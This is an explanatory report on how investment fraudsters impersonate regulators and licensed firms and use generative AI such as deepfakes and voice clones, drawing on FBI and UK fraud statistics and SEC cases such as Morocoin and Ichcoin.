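# Generative AI in investment fraud that impersonates regulators and licensed firms

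## How the fraud works and what it fakes

Investment fraud uses false statements to get people to hand over money for an investment. In one common form, fraudsters lie about official approval. They pose as a financial regulator, copy the identity of a licensed firm, forge a licence, or point to a government record that looks like a licence but is not one. *Impersonation Schemes* lists past warnings from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the sale of shares and other investments. In 2015, the SEC was already warning the public about impostors who demanded money.

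Fraudsters have since gained generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. In January 2024 the SEC, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, and an association of state and provincial securities regulators issued a joint warning, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud*, that fraudsters could use AI to clone voices, fake videos and produce realistic websites. The fraud worked before these tools existed, so the important questions are how much the tools add to it and which defences reduce the harm.

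### What a licence is and why fraudsters fake one

A financial licence is a regulator's permission to sell investments or advise people on them. In the UK, almost every firm that provides financial services must be authorised by or registered with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to the FCA's *How to check a firm or individual is authorised* (2023), an authorised firm meets certain standards and has permission to provide particular products, while a registered firm meets some requirements but cannot provide services that need authorisation. Customers of an authorised firm can usually complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes, and may get money back from a national compensation scheme if the firm collapses. Customers of a firm that is only registered are unlikely to have either protection.

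In the United States, "registered" is the usual word for a broker or adviser who is allowed to deal with the public, so it implies more there than in Britain.

Investors can look up a firm by name on the FCA's free Firm Checker website, select the product on offer, and see whether the firm has permission to sell it. The FCA also advises them to compare the phone number and email address listed there with those the seller gave, a step that is easy to skip. In the United States, a search tool on the SEC's site for investors leads to Form CRS, a short document in which each firm describes its services and gives contact details.

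Fraudsters fake licences because investors have few other ways to judge a stranger. A licence suggests that someone competent has examined the seller and that compensation is available if the seller fails. The SEC's *Beware of Fraudsters Impersonating Investment Professionals and Firms*, a December 2024 alert written with the FBI, warns that impersonators may encourage investors to research the professional whose name they have stolen. An investor who does so finds the real professional's record and registration number, which can make the fraudster look legitimate.

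### What the fraudsters fake

Regulator impersonation means posing as a financial regulator or its staff, or forging its documents. The SEC has published an example of a fake social media profile in the name of one of its commissioners, Hester Peirce. In Britain, the FCA (2021) warns that callers can make its real switchboard numbers appear on a target's phone (number spoofing). Fraudsters also copy its website and alter the warnings pages to make a scam firm appear authorised. Licensed firms are targets too. The FCA's *Alert for firms* records fake letters from March and April 2026 in the name of its deputy chief executive, Sarah Pritchard, with a false FCA phone number. The FCA never asks anyone to transfer money to it, so any such request is fraudulent.

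A clone firm is a fraudulent business that uses the name, registration number or branding of a genuinely licensed firm. The fraudsters may copy the firm's website and change only the phone number, according to the FCA's *Clone firms and individuals* (2016), or send the target to the genuine website but correspond from their own email address. Some claim that the firm's official contact details are out of date, so that the target won't use them to check.

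An entry on the FCA's warning list of unauthorised and clone firms shows how little a clone may copy from the real firm. The clone, "wisewealth ai", is listed with a San Francisco address that runs two streets together and five phone numbers, four of them with London codes. The entry also lists the firm it imitated, Wise Wealth Management Ltd, of Blackwood in South Wales, which has one phone number and no connection with the clone. A hurried investor who searched for "Wise Wealth" would find a real firm with a real reference number, and could tell the clone apart only by its address and phone numbers.

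Forged licence documents are the simplest fakes. The SEC does not issue registration certificates, so any such certificate a seller displays is false. Most investors have no reason to know this, and a certificate with a seal and a number looks like something a government would issue.

The most confusing kind of false approval relies on a self-filed record, a real entry in an official database that the filer made and that confers no licence to sell investments. One example is the record of an "exempt reporting adviser", a firm that advises only private funds such as hedge funds. Such a firm must send the SEC a form with some information about itself, which then appears on a government website. The firm is not registered, the SEC does not assess its abilities, and it may not advise individual members of the public. Another example is Form D, a notice about a sale of securities, which fraudsters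 present as a licence. The US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, also publishes a list of money services businesses, but it does not verify what they submit and a listing is not an endorsement, according to its *MSB Registration Web site* (2012).

Fraudsters combine these methods. In August 2026 the SEC charged 38 entities over adviser forms that it says contained false addresses, dead phone numbers and auditors that appear in no public registry (*False Forms ADV Filings*, 2026). Websites promoting some of the entities displayed fake certificates with the real file numbers that the entities received when they filed their forms. An investor who looked up one of these numbers would have found a match on an official site.

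### From first contact to the second fraud

The scheme often begins with an advertisement on social media or an unexpected message. The advertisement shows a famous investor or an invented expert and links to a group chat on WhatsApp or a similar app. The platform carrying the advertisement has two main ways to intervene. Advertiser verification checks who is placing an advertisement and, for finance, whether they hold a licence. A takedown removes a fraudulent website, account, advertisement or app, usually after some people have already seen it.

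In an investment club scam, fraudsters run a group chat where they pose as professionals and fellow investors to steer members into a fake platform or a manipulated stock. The SEC's *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams* describes a typical chat, in which a "professor" comments on the economy and recommends trades, an "assistant" deals with members individually, and other members post screenshots of their winnings.

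The leader then tells members to open an account on a particular website or app. The platform may be available in a well-known app store and may claim to be licensed by the SEC or other regulators. Members pay in, sometimes in cryptocurrency, and soon see a profit on the screen. On a fake platform no trading takes place, and the fraudsters choose the balance it displays. In a case described in its December 2024 alert, the SEC alleges that sham returns led many investors to put in more money.

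When a member tries to withdraw money, the fraudsters first demand a fee, tax or deposit, or claim that the SEC has frozen the account and that only a payment will unfreeze it. This is advance-fee fraud, in which fraudsters demand a payment to release money that does not exist or that they will never hand over. The demand seems plausible partly because the platform claimed a regulator's approval at the start. Once the member has paid, the fraudsters usually stop replying.

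Some victims then face a recovery scam, a second fraud that offers to help them get back what they lost in the first. The FCA (2019) notes that the original fraudsters may run it under a new name. Other criminals may also run it, since fraudsters can sell victims' details. Many recovery scammers pose as the regulator. In one common script identified by the FCA (2025), the caller claims that the FCA has recovered funds from a cryptocurrency wallet opened illegally in the target's name. Fraudsters can therefore use false authority throughout a scheme to reassure investors before the first payment, threaten them when they try to withdraw, and offer them help afterwards.

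In a pump-and-dump, also called ramp-and-dump, the group chat's leader tells members what to buy, and they buy real shares through a real broker instead of using a fake platform. Fraudsters use misleading promotion to push up the price of a thinly traded asset, then sell to the people they have drawn in. According to FINRA's *Social Media 'Investment Group' Imposter Scams Continue to Rise*, they often begin with a well-known stock, move members on to a cheap one that few people trade, and dictate how much to buy, when and at what price. Some early tips make money. The buying can go on for weeks or months before the fraudsters sell and the price collapses, according to the FBI's *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs Accessed on Social Media* (2025).

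When the fraud promotes a real listed share, the broker's licence is genuine and the account balance is accurate, so checking them reveals no problem. The adviser's apparent approval is false. In the Justice Department's *Hong Kong Businessman Indicted*, prosecutors allege that a man and his accomplices created at least ten shell companies and filed adviser forms for them with the SEC. Accomplices then allegedly used two of the companies' names in WhatsApp chats to promote a company listed on Nasdaq. Chat members who lose money in such schemes are often told they can recover it by transferring more.

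### What generative AI can add

Synthetic documents and video are the most visible tools. A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Fraudulent advertisements once relied on ordinary photographs of celebrities such as Cathie Wood, a US fund manager. By October 2024, FINRA (2024) was reporting deepfake videos of Wood and free tools that let people with little technical skill make them. AI can also produce the websites, letters and sign-up pages that accompany the video. A certificate can be forged with just a copied seal and an image editor, and the SEC did not mention AI when it described the fake certificates in its August 2026 cases.

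A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice from a recording. Fraudsters can find plenty of recordings of well-known financiers in podcasts, webinars and online videos, and they can match the cloned voice to a deepfake's lips with free software. The clone should matter most when the target knows how the person sounds, as with a television pundit or, in a different scam, a grandchild supposedly in distress. Almost no member of the public could recognise the voice of an FCA official, so a human caller with a spoofed number may impersonate one just as well.

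The remaining tool is automated conversation. A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI system that writes and answers in ordinary language. Fraudsters can use one to draft advertisements, video scripts or replies, or to run a chat agent, a program that converses with a target without a person writing each message. FINRA reported AI-written text in investment clubs in 2024, but said only that fraudsters might be using bots to pose as fellow members, or would probably do so later. The FBI wrote in July 2025 that some members "may be bots or fake accounts", though a bot that posts prepared messages needs no LLM. Using an LLM just for drafting could still make fake letters harder to recognise. The FCA still lists poor spelling and grammar among the signs of a fake letter, while FINRA warned that AI may in future help fraudsters remove nearly all such signs.

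These tools could increase harm in three ways: by reaching more targets, by lowering the cost of each target, and by persuading a larger share of them. A simple product shows how they fit together:

total loss = number of targets × share who pay × average loss per payer

A chat agent that only replaces a paid worker, sending the same messages to the same people, saves the fraudster wages but does not increase victims' losses. Losses rise when cheaper conversations make new targets worth pursuing. Suppose, with invented figures, that each target costs $5 of a worker's time and one in 500 pays. The fraudster needs $2,500 from each payer to break even. If the cost per target falls to 50 cents, $250 is enough, and people with small savings become worth pursuing. A persuasive deepfake could also raise losses by increasing the share of targets who pay, even if the number of targets stayed the same.

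### Tool or bait, and how firm the evidence is

Fraudsters use AI as a tool when they run a scheme with it, but they also use it as bait when they claim that it will earn the profits. They can make that claim without using any AI, as with "Our proprietary AI trading system can't lose!", a slogan in the joint warning of January 2024. Some schemes involve both. In its case against the platform Morocoin and others, the SEC (2025) alleges that investment clubs attracted members with supposedly AI-generated tips and that social media advertisements for the clubs included deepfakes. The "ai" in "wisewealth ai", however, is no evidence that the people behind it used AI. Counting every fraud that mentions AI as one that AI made possible would therefore overstate the technology's role, perhaps greatly.

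Evidence that fraudsters used AI as a tool comes in three grades. AI use is confirmed when forensic work on a file or device has shown it or a fraudster has admitted it. It is alleged when an official charge or alert states it. Allegations vary in strength because prosecutors must prove a charge against particular defendants, whereas an alert may mention only what fraudsters "may" do. AI use is inferred when a victim or observer has guessed it. In November 2026, for example, the FCA (2026) published research on how many UK adults say they have seen an investment promotion that they believe used AI. Such beliefs can be wrong, since a viewer may mistake a clumsily edited clip for a deepfake or fail to suspect a good one.

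## What complaint records and surveys show

Most national figures on AI in investment fraud come from victims' reports. Victims describe what they noticed and thought worth mentioning, so AI use is nearly always inferred. The figures still give a sense of scale if the reader knows how each agency counted.

### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first edition to count complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364, with losses of about $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses, far more than any other type of crime.

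Complaints that mention AI are still a small minority of the investment fraud that Americans reported that year:

| FBI category, 2025 | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.65 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
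| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 (0.8%) | $798 million | $7.1 million (0.9%) |

The FBI's definition of "AI related" is broad, covering any complaint whose information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and assign a crime type and a loss, but the definition does not require anyone to examine the video or the chat. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, which overstates what the FBI measured.

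The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. It covers about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI complaints and $799 million of the $893 million. Some of the remaining complaints may be investment fraud. Across all complaints, about 240,000 have no type either, so the 6% share could be slightly too high or too low.

Victims who mentioned AI in an investment complaint lost about $145,000 on average, against $117,000 for other investment complaints. AI may make the fraud more persuasive, but people who lost more may also write longer accounts, which are more likely to mention AI, and schemes that promise AI trading may attract people with more to invest. A few very large losses could also have raised the average for AI complaints, which is based on 4,356 complaints. The figures do not suggest that fraudsters aim AI at older people in particular, since people aged 60 or over bore 39% of the losses in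 AI complaints and 37% of all losses.

The FBI has no complaint category for regulator impersonation. The closest is government impersonation, which covers anyone who poses as an official to collect or extort money, and much of it probably has nothing to do with investments. Government impersonation complaints nearly doubled in a year, from 17,367 to 32,424, but only 260 mention AI. The category also misses cases because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. A complaint about a fake trading platform that claimed SEC approval, for example, would probably count as investment fraud.

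Two smaller FBI counts relate more directly to these schemes. Victims filed about 1,600 complaints about investment club scams, with losses of $160 million. Those complaints probably represent a fraction of the real number, because the FBI also describes fake investment groups as a common feature of cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion. Victims filed 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency, with losses of $1.4 billion, though that sum may include money lost in the original fraud. The FBI noted an increase in complaints about recovery scammers who posed as government officials.

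The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, separately recorded $7.9 billion in investment scam losses in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. A victim can report to both agencies, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

### The British counts

People in England, Wales and Northern Ireland report fraud to one national service, Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud in December 2025. The City of London Police, the lead force for fraud, publishes the figures. In 2025 the service received 34,673 reports of investment fraud, 31% more than the year before, with losses of £879.8 million (*UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*, 2026). Losses in 2024 were over £649 million (*Over £649m lost to investment fraud in 2024*, 2025).

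The police do not attribute the whole rise in reports to more fraud. Many victims discovered the fraud only when they checked their investments, and reports peaked in July and September, when people often do so.

According to figures the City of London Police published in September 2026, reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in the financial year 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26. Losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

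The FCA used the same two report counts in a November 2026 press release, reproduced in Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*, and called them reports of investment fraud that mention suspected AI. According to the police, however, the 956 reports cover all types of fraud, and investment fraud is only the largest group. Some victims, for example, believed that criminals had cloned voices to get past telephone banking security. The police hold the records, so their description is the safer one, which means that fewer than 956 investment fraud reports mention AI.

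The FCA also gave an average loss of £28,188 for "investment fraud victims", with no mention of AI. Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) gave this figure as the loss of "the average victim" in the same sentence as the AI reports, which makes it easy to misread as the average loss to AI scams.

The FCA's average loss of £28,188 almost certainly covers investment fraud victims in general, not only those who mentioned AI. If all 956 people who mentioned AI had lost that much, their losses would have totalled £26.9 million, nearly three times the £9.6 million that the police recorded. The police total works out at about £10,000 per report. The £28,188 could still describe AI cases if about two-thirds of the 956 had lost nothing and the FCA had left them out of its average. But it is also close to £25,612, the average that the police give for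 all investment fraud victims in 2025.

In the UK, reports that mention AI involve smaller losses than the average investment fraud, but in the United States they involve larger losses. The UK figure includes other types of fraud, which may explain the difference.

### A worked example: the share of UK reports that mention AI

Dividing the AI reports by all investment fraud reports gives a rough ceiling:

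956 ÷ 34,673 = 2.8%

The true share is lower because some of the 956 reports concern other types of fraud. If half concerned investment fraud, the share would be 1.4%. The same calculation for money gives 1.1% (£9.6 million out of £879.8 million).

The AI reports run from April 2025 to March 2026 and the investment fraud reports from January to December 2025, so the two counts overlap for nine months. The national service also changed partway through, and the new one may have prompted victims for different details. The difference in periods has little effect on the result. If investment fraud reports were 20% higher in the financial year than in the calendar year, the ceiling would fall only to 2.3%.

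The American share, 6.0%, is more than twice the British one. Different definitions could explain much of the gap, because the FBI includes any reference to AI, while the British police count reports in which the victim identified it as a factor. Comparisons with other countries are even harder because agencies categorize fraud differently. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *CAFC 2024 Annual Statistical Report* covers more than 30 types of fraud, while the FBI's tables have 26 types of crime.

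Totals differ widely even within Britain. UK Finance, the trade association for banks, put investment fraud losses at £221 million, a quarter of the police figure, according to Professional Adviser's *Advisers need 'robust' scam protections as investment fraud losses hit £221m* (2026). The police use losses reported by victims, while UK Finance uses cases recorded by banks. Both sources show losses rising, by 36% in the police figures and 40% in the banks'. Tennant (2026), in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, attributes the growth in fraud "in large part" to criminals' use of AI, but loss totals cannot show how fraudsters persuaded their victims.

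### Reports of people impersonating the FCA

In the first half of 2025, the FCA received 4,465 reports from people who had dealt with someone posing as the regulator. About one in nine of them (480) had paid the fraudsters.

The share of all targets who pay could be much lower than one in nine, because many people who hang up on a fake official never tell the FCA. But victims who still believe the caller have no reason to report the fraud, which could make the true share higher. The totals also do not separate callers who used a cloned voice or an AI-written letter from those who used only a script and a spoofed number.

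### Why the counts can be too low or too high

The counts are too low if victims do not suspect a good deepfake or a message written by an LLM. The FBI infers from the gap between its figures of $632 million and more than $8 billion that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would be the same if fraudsters rarely used AI.

Undercounting is probably worst for the uses of AI that victims never see. In the British reports, victims commonly described AI-generated videos in which trusted public figures seemed to endorse an investment. Few would know if a fraudster had used an LLM to translate a sales script or draft a forged letter from a regulator. The British total may therefore be closer to a count of recognised deepfakes than of all frauds that used AI.

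The counts can also be too high, because the FBI's definition includes complaints where fraudsters only mentioned AI to attract victims. The $632 million may include many such cases, and the published totals do not separate them from cases where fraudsters used AI as a tool.

Other reports rest on a guess or on something the victim read later. The City of London Police describe a victim who invested after seeing a social media video of a celebrity promoting an opportunity. The victim later found warnings, which may well have been right, suggesting that AI had generated the video.

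The published figures don't show whether the undercount or the overcount is larger. Even a correct total could include the wrong cases, because the undercount mostly leaves out frauds that used AI as a tool, while the overcount mostly adds frauds that only mentioned AI to attract victims.

### What the public believes it has seen

Surveys reach people who never reported a fraud or never lost money to one. In the FCA's research, 33% of UK adults said they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. That is roughly 18 million people, compared with 956 reports to the police of fraud involving AI. Most people who see a suspicious advertisement presumably scroll past it, so few sightings lead to a police report.

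The 33% figure measures what respondents believed, and some of the promotions may have been legitimate, since licensed firms can also use AI to make advertisements. People who thought they had seen a fake promotion featuring a well-known person most often named Martin Lewis, a British consumer finance journalist.

According to the FCA's figures in Actuarial Post, 62% of adults said they could identify an investment scam that used AI, but only 49% thought they could tell whether someone had used AI to generate or alter a recording of a well-known person. These answers don't show how well people can detect fakes, which would take a test with real and cloned voices.

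The FCA described people under 35 as the most confident and the most exposed. In that group, 74% said they could identify an AI investment scam and 56% believed they had seen an AI-generated promotion. Only 38% would check whether a firm was authorised before investing, compared with 73% of people over 65. The FCA offers its Firm Checker for checking authorisation. Younger adults may see more of these promotions because they spend more time on social media, or they may be quicker to suspect AI.

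The group most exposed to fraud is also not necessarily the one that loses the most money. In the FBI's 2025 figures, people in their twenties filed 6,102 investment fraud complaints and lost about $27,000 on average, while people aged 60 or over filed 16,926 and lost about $208,000 on average. Older people usually have more savings to lose, so a prevention campaign aimed at the most exposed group could miss most of the losses.

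### Whether AI has raised total losses

British reports that mention AI rose almost fivefold in a year. Over a similar period, fraud overall rose by an estimated 8%, to over 4 million incidents in the year to September 2025, according to Crime Survey for England and Wales figures cited by the London Assembly. The survey asks people about crimes they have experienced, including those they never reported.

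Reports that mention AI can rise quickly even if fraudsters use it no more than before. Suppose, with invented figures, that fraudsters used AI in 3,000 cases in each of two years. If 6% of those victims mentioned AI to the police in the first year, the police would count 180 reports. If news coverage and official warnings raised the share to 32% in the second year, the police would count 960, even though the number of AI frauds and the money lost had not changed.

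Fraudsters may also use AI in place of older methods. Someone who pays after watching a deepfake of a famous investor might still have paid if shown an ordinary photograph with an invented quotation. In that case, the complaint would mention AI even though the loss would have happened without it.

The loss figures do not settle the question either. In the United States, investment fraud losses rose by about $2.0 billion between 2023 and 2024, before the FBI counted AI complaints, and by $2.1 billion between 2024 and 2025. In the second period, complaints rose by 52%, while the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. Cheaper AI tools could produce that pattern by letting fraudsters reach more people with smaller savings, but so could an increase in ordinary advertising, wider use of cryptocurrency, or a greater willingness to report.

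The average loss published by British police hardly changed between the year from January 2023, when the City of London Police put it at £25,110, and 2025, when it was £25,612. The earlier average may not be comparable, because dividing that year's total losses by its number of reports gives only about £20,300. Losses in reports that mention AI rose by £8.4 million between the two financial years, which is less than 4% of the £231 million rise in all investment fraud losses between 2024 and 2025. AI's contribution could be larger because of undercounting.

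Specialists could collect better data by taking a random sample of complaints and examining the videos, voice messages and chats that victims had saved. They would record separately whether fraudsters used AI to run the scheme or only advertised AI. Repeating this the same way every year would show whether AI use was growing or victims were only mentioning it more often. A yearly survey that asked victims the same questions would help correct for changes in how many of them report fraud.

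To measure how much AI adds to fraud losses, researchers would need to know what the same fraudsters would have earned without it. The best evidence would be a scam operation's records from before and after it adopted an AI tool, showing how many people it contacted, how many paid and how much each lost. Social media companies could supply some of this data because they know how many people saw a fraudulent advertisement and how many clicked on it. Researchers could then compare deepfake advertisements with ordinary ones for the same scheme, and trace how many of the people who clicked went on to pay.

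## What regulators' alerts and court cases show about forged credentials and cloned officials

Complaint totals depend on what victims noticed. Regulators can find out more because they can subpoena bank records, company registrations and internet accounts, and they can describe a scheme in court filings from the first advertisement to the last payment. Their alerts are shorter and usually leave out names and numbers. Alerts and filings are evidence that something has happened, but not of how often. None of the AI use described below is graded as confirmed, and most of it is alleged.

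### The Morocoin case

In December 2025 the SEC sued seven companies in federal court in Colorado: three supposed crypto trading platforms (Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor) and four investment clubs (AI Wealth, Lane Wealth, AI Investment Education Foundation and Zenith). The following allegations come from the SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025).

The clubs AI Wealth and Lane Wealth ran from January to June 2024 and sent their members to the platform Morocoin. From July 2024 to January 2025, AI Investment Education Foundation sent its members to Berge, and Zenith sent its members to Cirkor. The SEC treats the four clubs and three platforms as one operation. One person in Beijing paid to register three of the clubs, and money from investors in all three platforms went through the same bank account.

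People joined the clubs through social media advertisements, some with deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals. Each club was a WhatsApp group with the usual "professor" and "assistant", who both sent trading tips that they attributed to AI "signals". At least some of the screenshots of winning trades appear to have come from people working for the scheme.

Once members trusted the tips, the professors moved them on to crypto and vouched for the platforms. The AI Wealth professor said he trusted Morocoin because it held "both MSB/NFA licenses". MSB (money services business) refers to the FinCEN listing, which involves no vetting, and the NFA is the National Futures Association, which oversees US futures firms. Cirkor's website claimed licences from the NFA and the SEC. A Berge customer service agent sent some investors the company's FinCEN and Colorado registrations.

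None of the platforms held an SEC or NFA licence, but Berge's FinCEN and company registrations existed, so an investor who looked them up would have found them. AI Investment Education Foundation had also filed an adviser form with the SEC in late June 2024, days before its club began operating. The SEC describes no forged certificate in the case. The fraudsters lied about licences and relied on records they had filed themselves.

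### Where the Morocoin investors lost their money

The platforms displayed live crypto prices and an account balance for each investor, but nobody traded anything. The professors then promoted "security token offerings", which they compared to a company's first sale of shares. They offered three tokens, each with a website and an invented company that supposedly worked on brain-computer interfaces, satellite communications or humanoid robots. The Lane Wealth assistant told members that the brain-computer token would increase their funds by at least 500% in a week.

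Many investors put in more money for these offerings, and some took out loans through the platform with their club as guarantor. The loans appeared on screen, but no money changed hands. One investor, whom the AI Wealth assistant had urged to put in at least $1 million, believed the investment had grown to about $28 million. Another handed $18,900 in cash to a courier, wired $97,000 and "borrowed" $800,000, and thought she had made more than $25 million.

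The platforms later used the loans as a reason to refuse withdrawals, saying investors first had to repay them with money from outside their accounts. The AI Wealth professor described repayment as a battle to protect the club's reputation, and the Lane Wealth assistant warned that the club would go bankrupt if members did not pay. Investors who repaid still could not withdraw their money.

Another demand used the SEC's name. In June 2024 Morocoin told investors that the SEC was investigating it, that all accounts would be frozen for about three years, and that they had ten days to withdraw their money. They could speed up the withdrawal by paying a fee, again with money from outside the account. Berge and Cirkor posted similar notices in January 2025. A notice from the platform was enough to make some investors pay, without anyone having to impersonate an SEC official.

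The SEC traced $7.4 million in cryptocurrency from 57 investors and $6.6 million in ordinary money from 26 investors, or about $14.0 million. Some people may have paid both ways, so the average loss was between roughly $169,000 and $246,000. Most of the losses came from money investors added for the token offerings and from the fees.

### AI as bait and as tool in the same case

In the Morocoin case, AI served mostly as bait. Two of the clubs had "AI" in their names. The professors and assistants credited their tips to AI software that, according to the SEC, did not exist. The AI Wealth professor also claimed that an AI program had valued the invented satellite company at $20 billion.

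In the SEC's complaint of 177 numbered paragraphs, the only evidence that fraudsters used AI as a tool is one sentence alleging that some of the advertisements contained deepfakes. The SEC does not say how many did, which clubs ran them, whom the deepfakes imitated, or how investigators recognised them as fakes. The use of deepfakes is an allegation in a formal charge, which the SEC would have to prove if a defendant contested it.

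Press coverage made AI look more important than the SEC's account did. The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million* reported that "many" of the advertisements used deepfakes, where the SEC had written "some". It also reported that the companies filled the chats with AI-generated investment tips, but the SEC alleges that they lied about using AI to produce the tips. Someone counting AI-enabled frauds from news stories would therefore record two uses of AI as a tool in this case, although the complaint supports only one.

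The deepfakes may still have mattered, since investors had to respond to an advertisement before they met a professor. But a team with a website and a script could have done everything after that without deepfakes, including the steps that caused most of the losses. The team may also have used an LLM to write the messages. Some messages are clumsy, such as the promise of "a 0 risk advantage and 100% explosive profits!", which suggests a person or a poor translation. This evidence is weak because the same team could have written some messages and generated others.

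### How the Morocoin case stands

Law360's case page, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Morocoin Tech Corp. et al* (2025), lists the filing but no ruling, so the allegations about the $14 million appear to be untested in court. The SEC is seeking injunctions and civil penalties against all seven companies and wants the three platforms to give up the money with interest.

Collecting it will be difficult. By the time the SEC sued, Washington State had dissolved three of the companies and Colorado listed the other four as delinquent. The investors' money had gone overseas, some of it through accounts held by Chinese or Burmese people in Southeast Asia. The SEC named no individuals as defendants.

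The SEC has won a judgment against one of the seven, AI Investment Education Foundation, but in a separate case. It sued the foundation in November 2025 over false statements in the adviser form, and the court entered a final judgment by default on 20 April 2026, according to the SEC (2026). A court enters a default judgment when a defendant fails to defend itself, so the SEC did not have to prove its allegations at trial. The judgment concerns only the form, not the WhatsApp club, the tokens or the deepfakes.

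### Forged certificates in court

Other SEC cases do involve forged documents. The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) against Ichcoin Tech, a New York company that ran a fake trading app, describes a counterfeit SEC certificate in detail. The fraudsters posted it on the company's website, and the "professor" of an online "business school" showed it to investors. It carried the company's name, an address in Albany, the words "Broker" and "Investment Adviser", and a registration number from the industry's official database.

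The same address and number appeared in an adviser form that Ichcoin filed with the SEC in January 2024. The number belonged to an 87-year-old retired man in Georgia who had no connection with the company and had not worked for a regulated firm since 1987. Someone who searched for it could have found a person with a real career in the industry. The address was the office of an agent that receives legal papers for the company.

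The certificate also contained mistakes that a careful reader could have caught. Its heading had a comma in place of the last full stop in "U.S.", and it cited "US Federal Law No.15 80b-1", a garbled reference to the statute on investment advisers. Its date, October 2022, was also wrong, because the company was still called Indicator Global then and did not take the name Ichcoin until December 2023. These errors don't show how the fraudster made the certificate, since they could have come from a careless translator with an image editor or from an early image generator, which often garbled text.

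At least three people lost money to Ichcoin, one of them about $1.9 million. At least one investor said everything appeared legitimate because Ichcoin had presented its SEC credentials to the WhatsApp group. In the complaint, AI appears only in Instagram posts that tried to attract investors by promoting it as a way to generate returns.

A fraudster can also start from a genuine document. In 2026 the SEC sued Nathan Fuller, a Texas man, over a crypto trading scheme that ran from at least October 2022 to mid-2024, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2026). InvestmentNews' *SEC sues Texas man over alleged $12.3 million AI crypto scheme* reports allegations that Fuller claimed a Texas money-transmitter licence he did not hold and made up an insurer. He also allegedly altered the certificate for a real $2 million general-liability policy to show $5 million of professional-liability cover. People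 could alter a scanned page this way long before generative AI.

The largest and most recent of these cases is the SEC's November 2026 suit against eight entities that allegedly took at least $37 million from more than 1,500 US investors between August 2024 and May 2026. CoinLab's *SEC charges eight entities over alleged $37M crypto scheme* (2026) describes fake SEC certificates, advertisements that led to WhatsApp groups, and filings with the SEC, FINRA or FinCEN that made the companies look supervised. The operators used four pairs of advisers and platforms, one after another. The SEC's *Eight Entities Used Fake Crypto Asset Trading Platforms* (2026) describes the entities as based in Colorado but probably run by people overseas.

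Two of the accused companies had publicly denied being scams. Visionary Finance's *Convergent Wealth Advisors CNWA and RealSimple Crypto Exchange RSCX Issue Statement* is a press release in which Convergent calls itself a registered investment advisory firm and blames the allegations on people who impersonate it to collect "recovery fees". If the SEC is right, a sham adviser was claiming to be the victim of impostors. An investor who searched for the company's name and "scam" might have found this statement and felt reassured. An LLM could write such a press release in seconds and a publicist could write one in an hour, so readers can't tell from the text whether AI was used.

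Fraudsters can also build a scheme's advertising around AI without any sign that they used it. In September 2026 the SEC sued two platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, over alleged losses of more than $15 million. According to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026), TSAI Pro told customers they could rent AI bots to trade for them, and Cryptoaiml's chat groups offered AI-generated stock tips. No trading took place on either platform. Cryptoaiml claimed SEC oversight based on a notice it had filed in 2024, which allegedly included a fake name.

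The table lists the SEC cases in which a company claimed official approval. The entries for the first three are based on SEC documents, and those for the last two on press reports.

| Case | Alleged losses | False approval | AI as bait | AI as tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocoin and six others, December 2025 | At least $14 million | Claims of SEC and NFA licences; self-filed records | Trading "signals" | Deepfakes in some advertisements |
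| 38 entities, August 2026 | Not given | False adviser forms; some fake certificates | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Ichcoin, August 2026 | About $1.9 million from one of at least three victims | Fake certificate; false adviser form | Promises of AI-generated returns | None mentioned |
| Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, September 2026 | More than $15 million | Claims of SEC oversight; self-filed notice | Trading bots and stock tips | None mentioned |
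| Eight entities, November 2026 | At least $37 million | Fake certificates; self-filed records | None mentioned | None mentioned |

### What generative AI changes about forgery

AI has a larger role in forgery in regulators' alerts than in these cases. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and other derivatives, has warned that criminals can use generative AI to fake government and financial documents, according to Global Relay's *CFTC warns of AI-powered scams in new advisory on fraud risks*. It also warned of AI-made images, voices and videos that serve as false proof of identity. These warnings describe what fraudsters can do, and the article mentions no particular forged document.

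FINRA's *Protecting Yourself From Regulator Imposter Scams* (2026) describes fraudsters who send documents with FINRA's name and logo, "signatures" of regulators who do not exist and pictures of realistic staff badges. They write from email domains such as finra.eu, which has no connection with FINRA. FINRA mentions AI when discussing voices and video, but it does not attribute the badges or signatures to AI.

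AI makes little difference to a single forged certificate. The Ichcoin fraudsters took nearly $2 million from one investor with a certificate that had a punctuation error in its heading. An investor who doesn't know that the SEC issues no certificates probably won't notice such an error.

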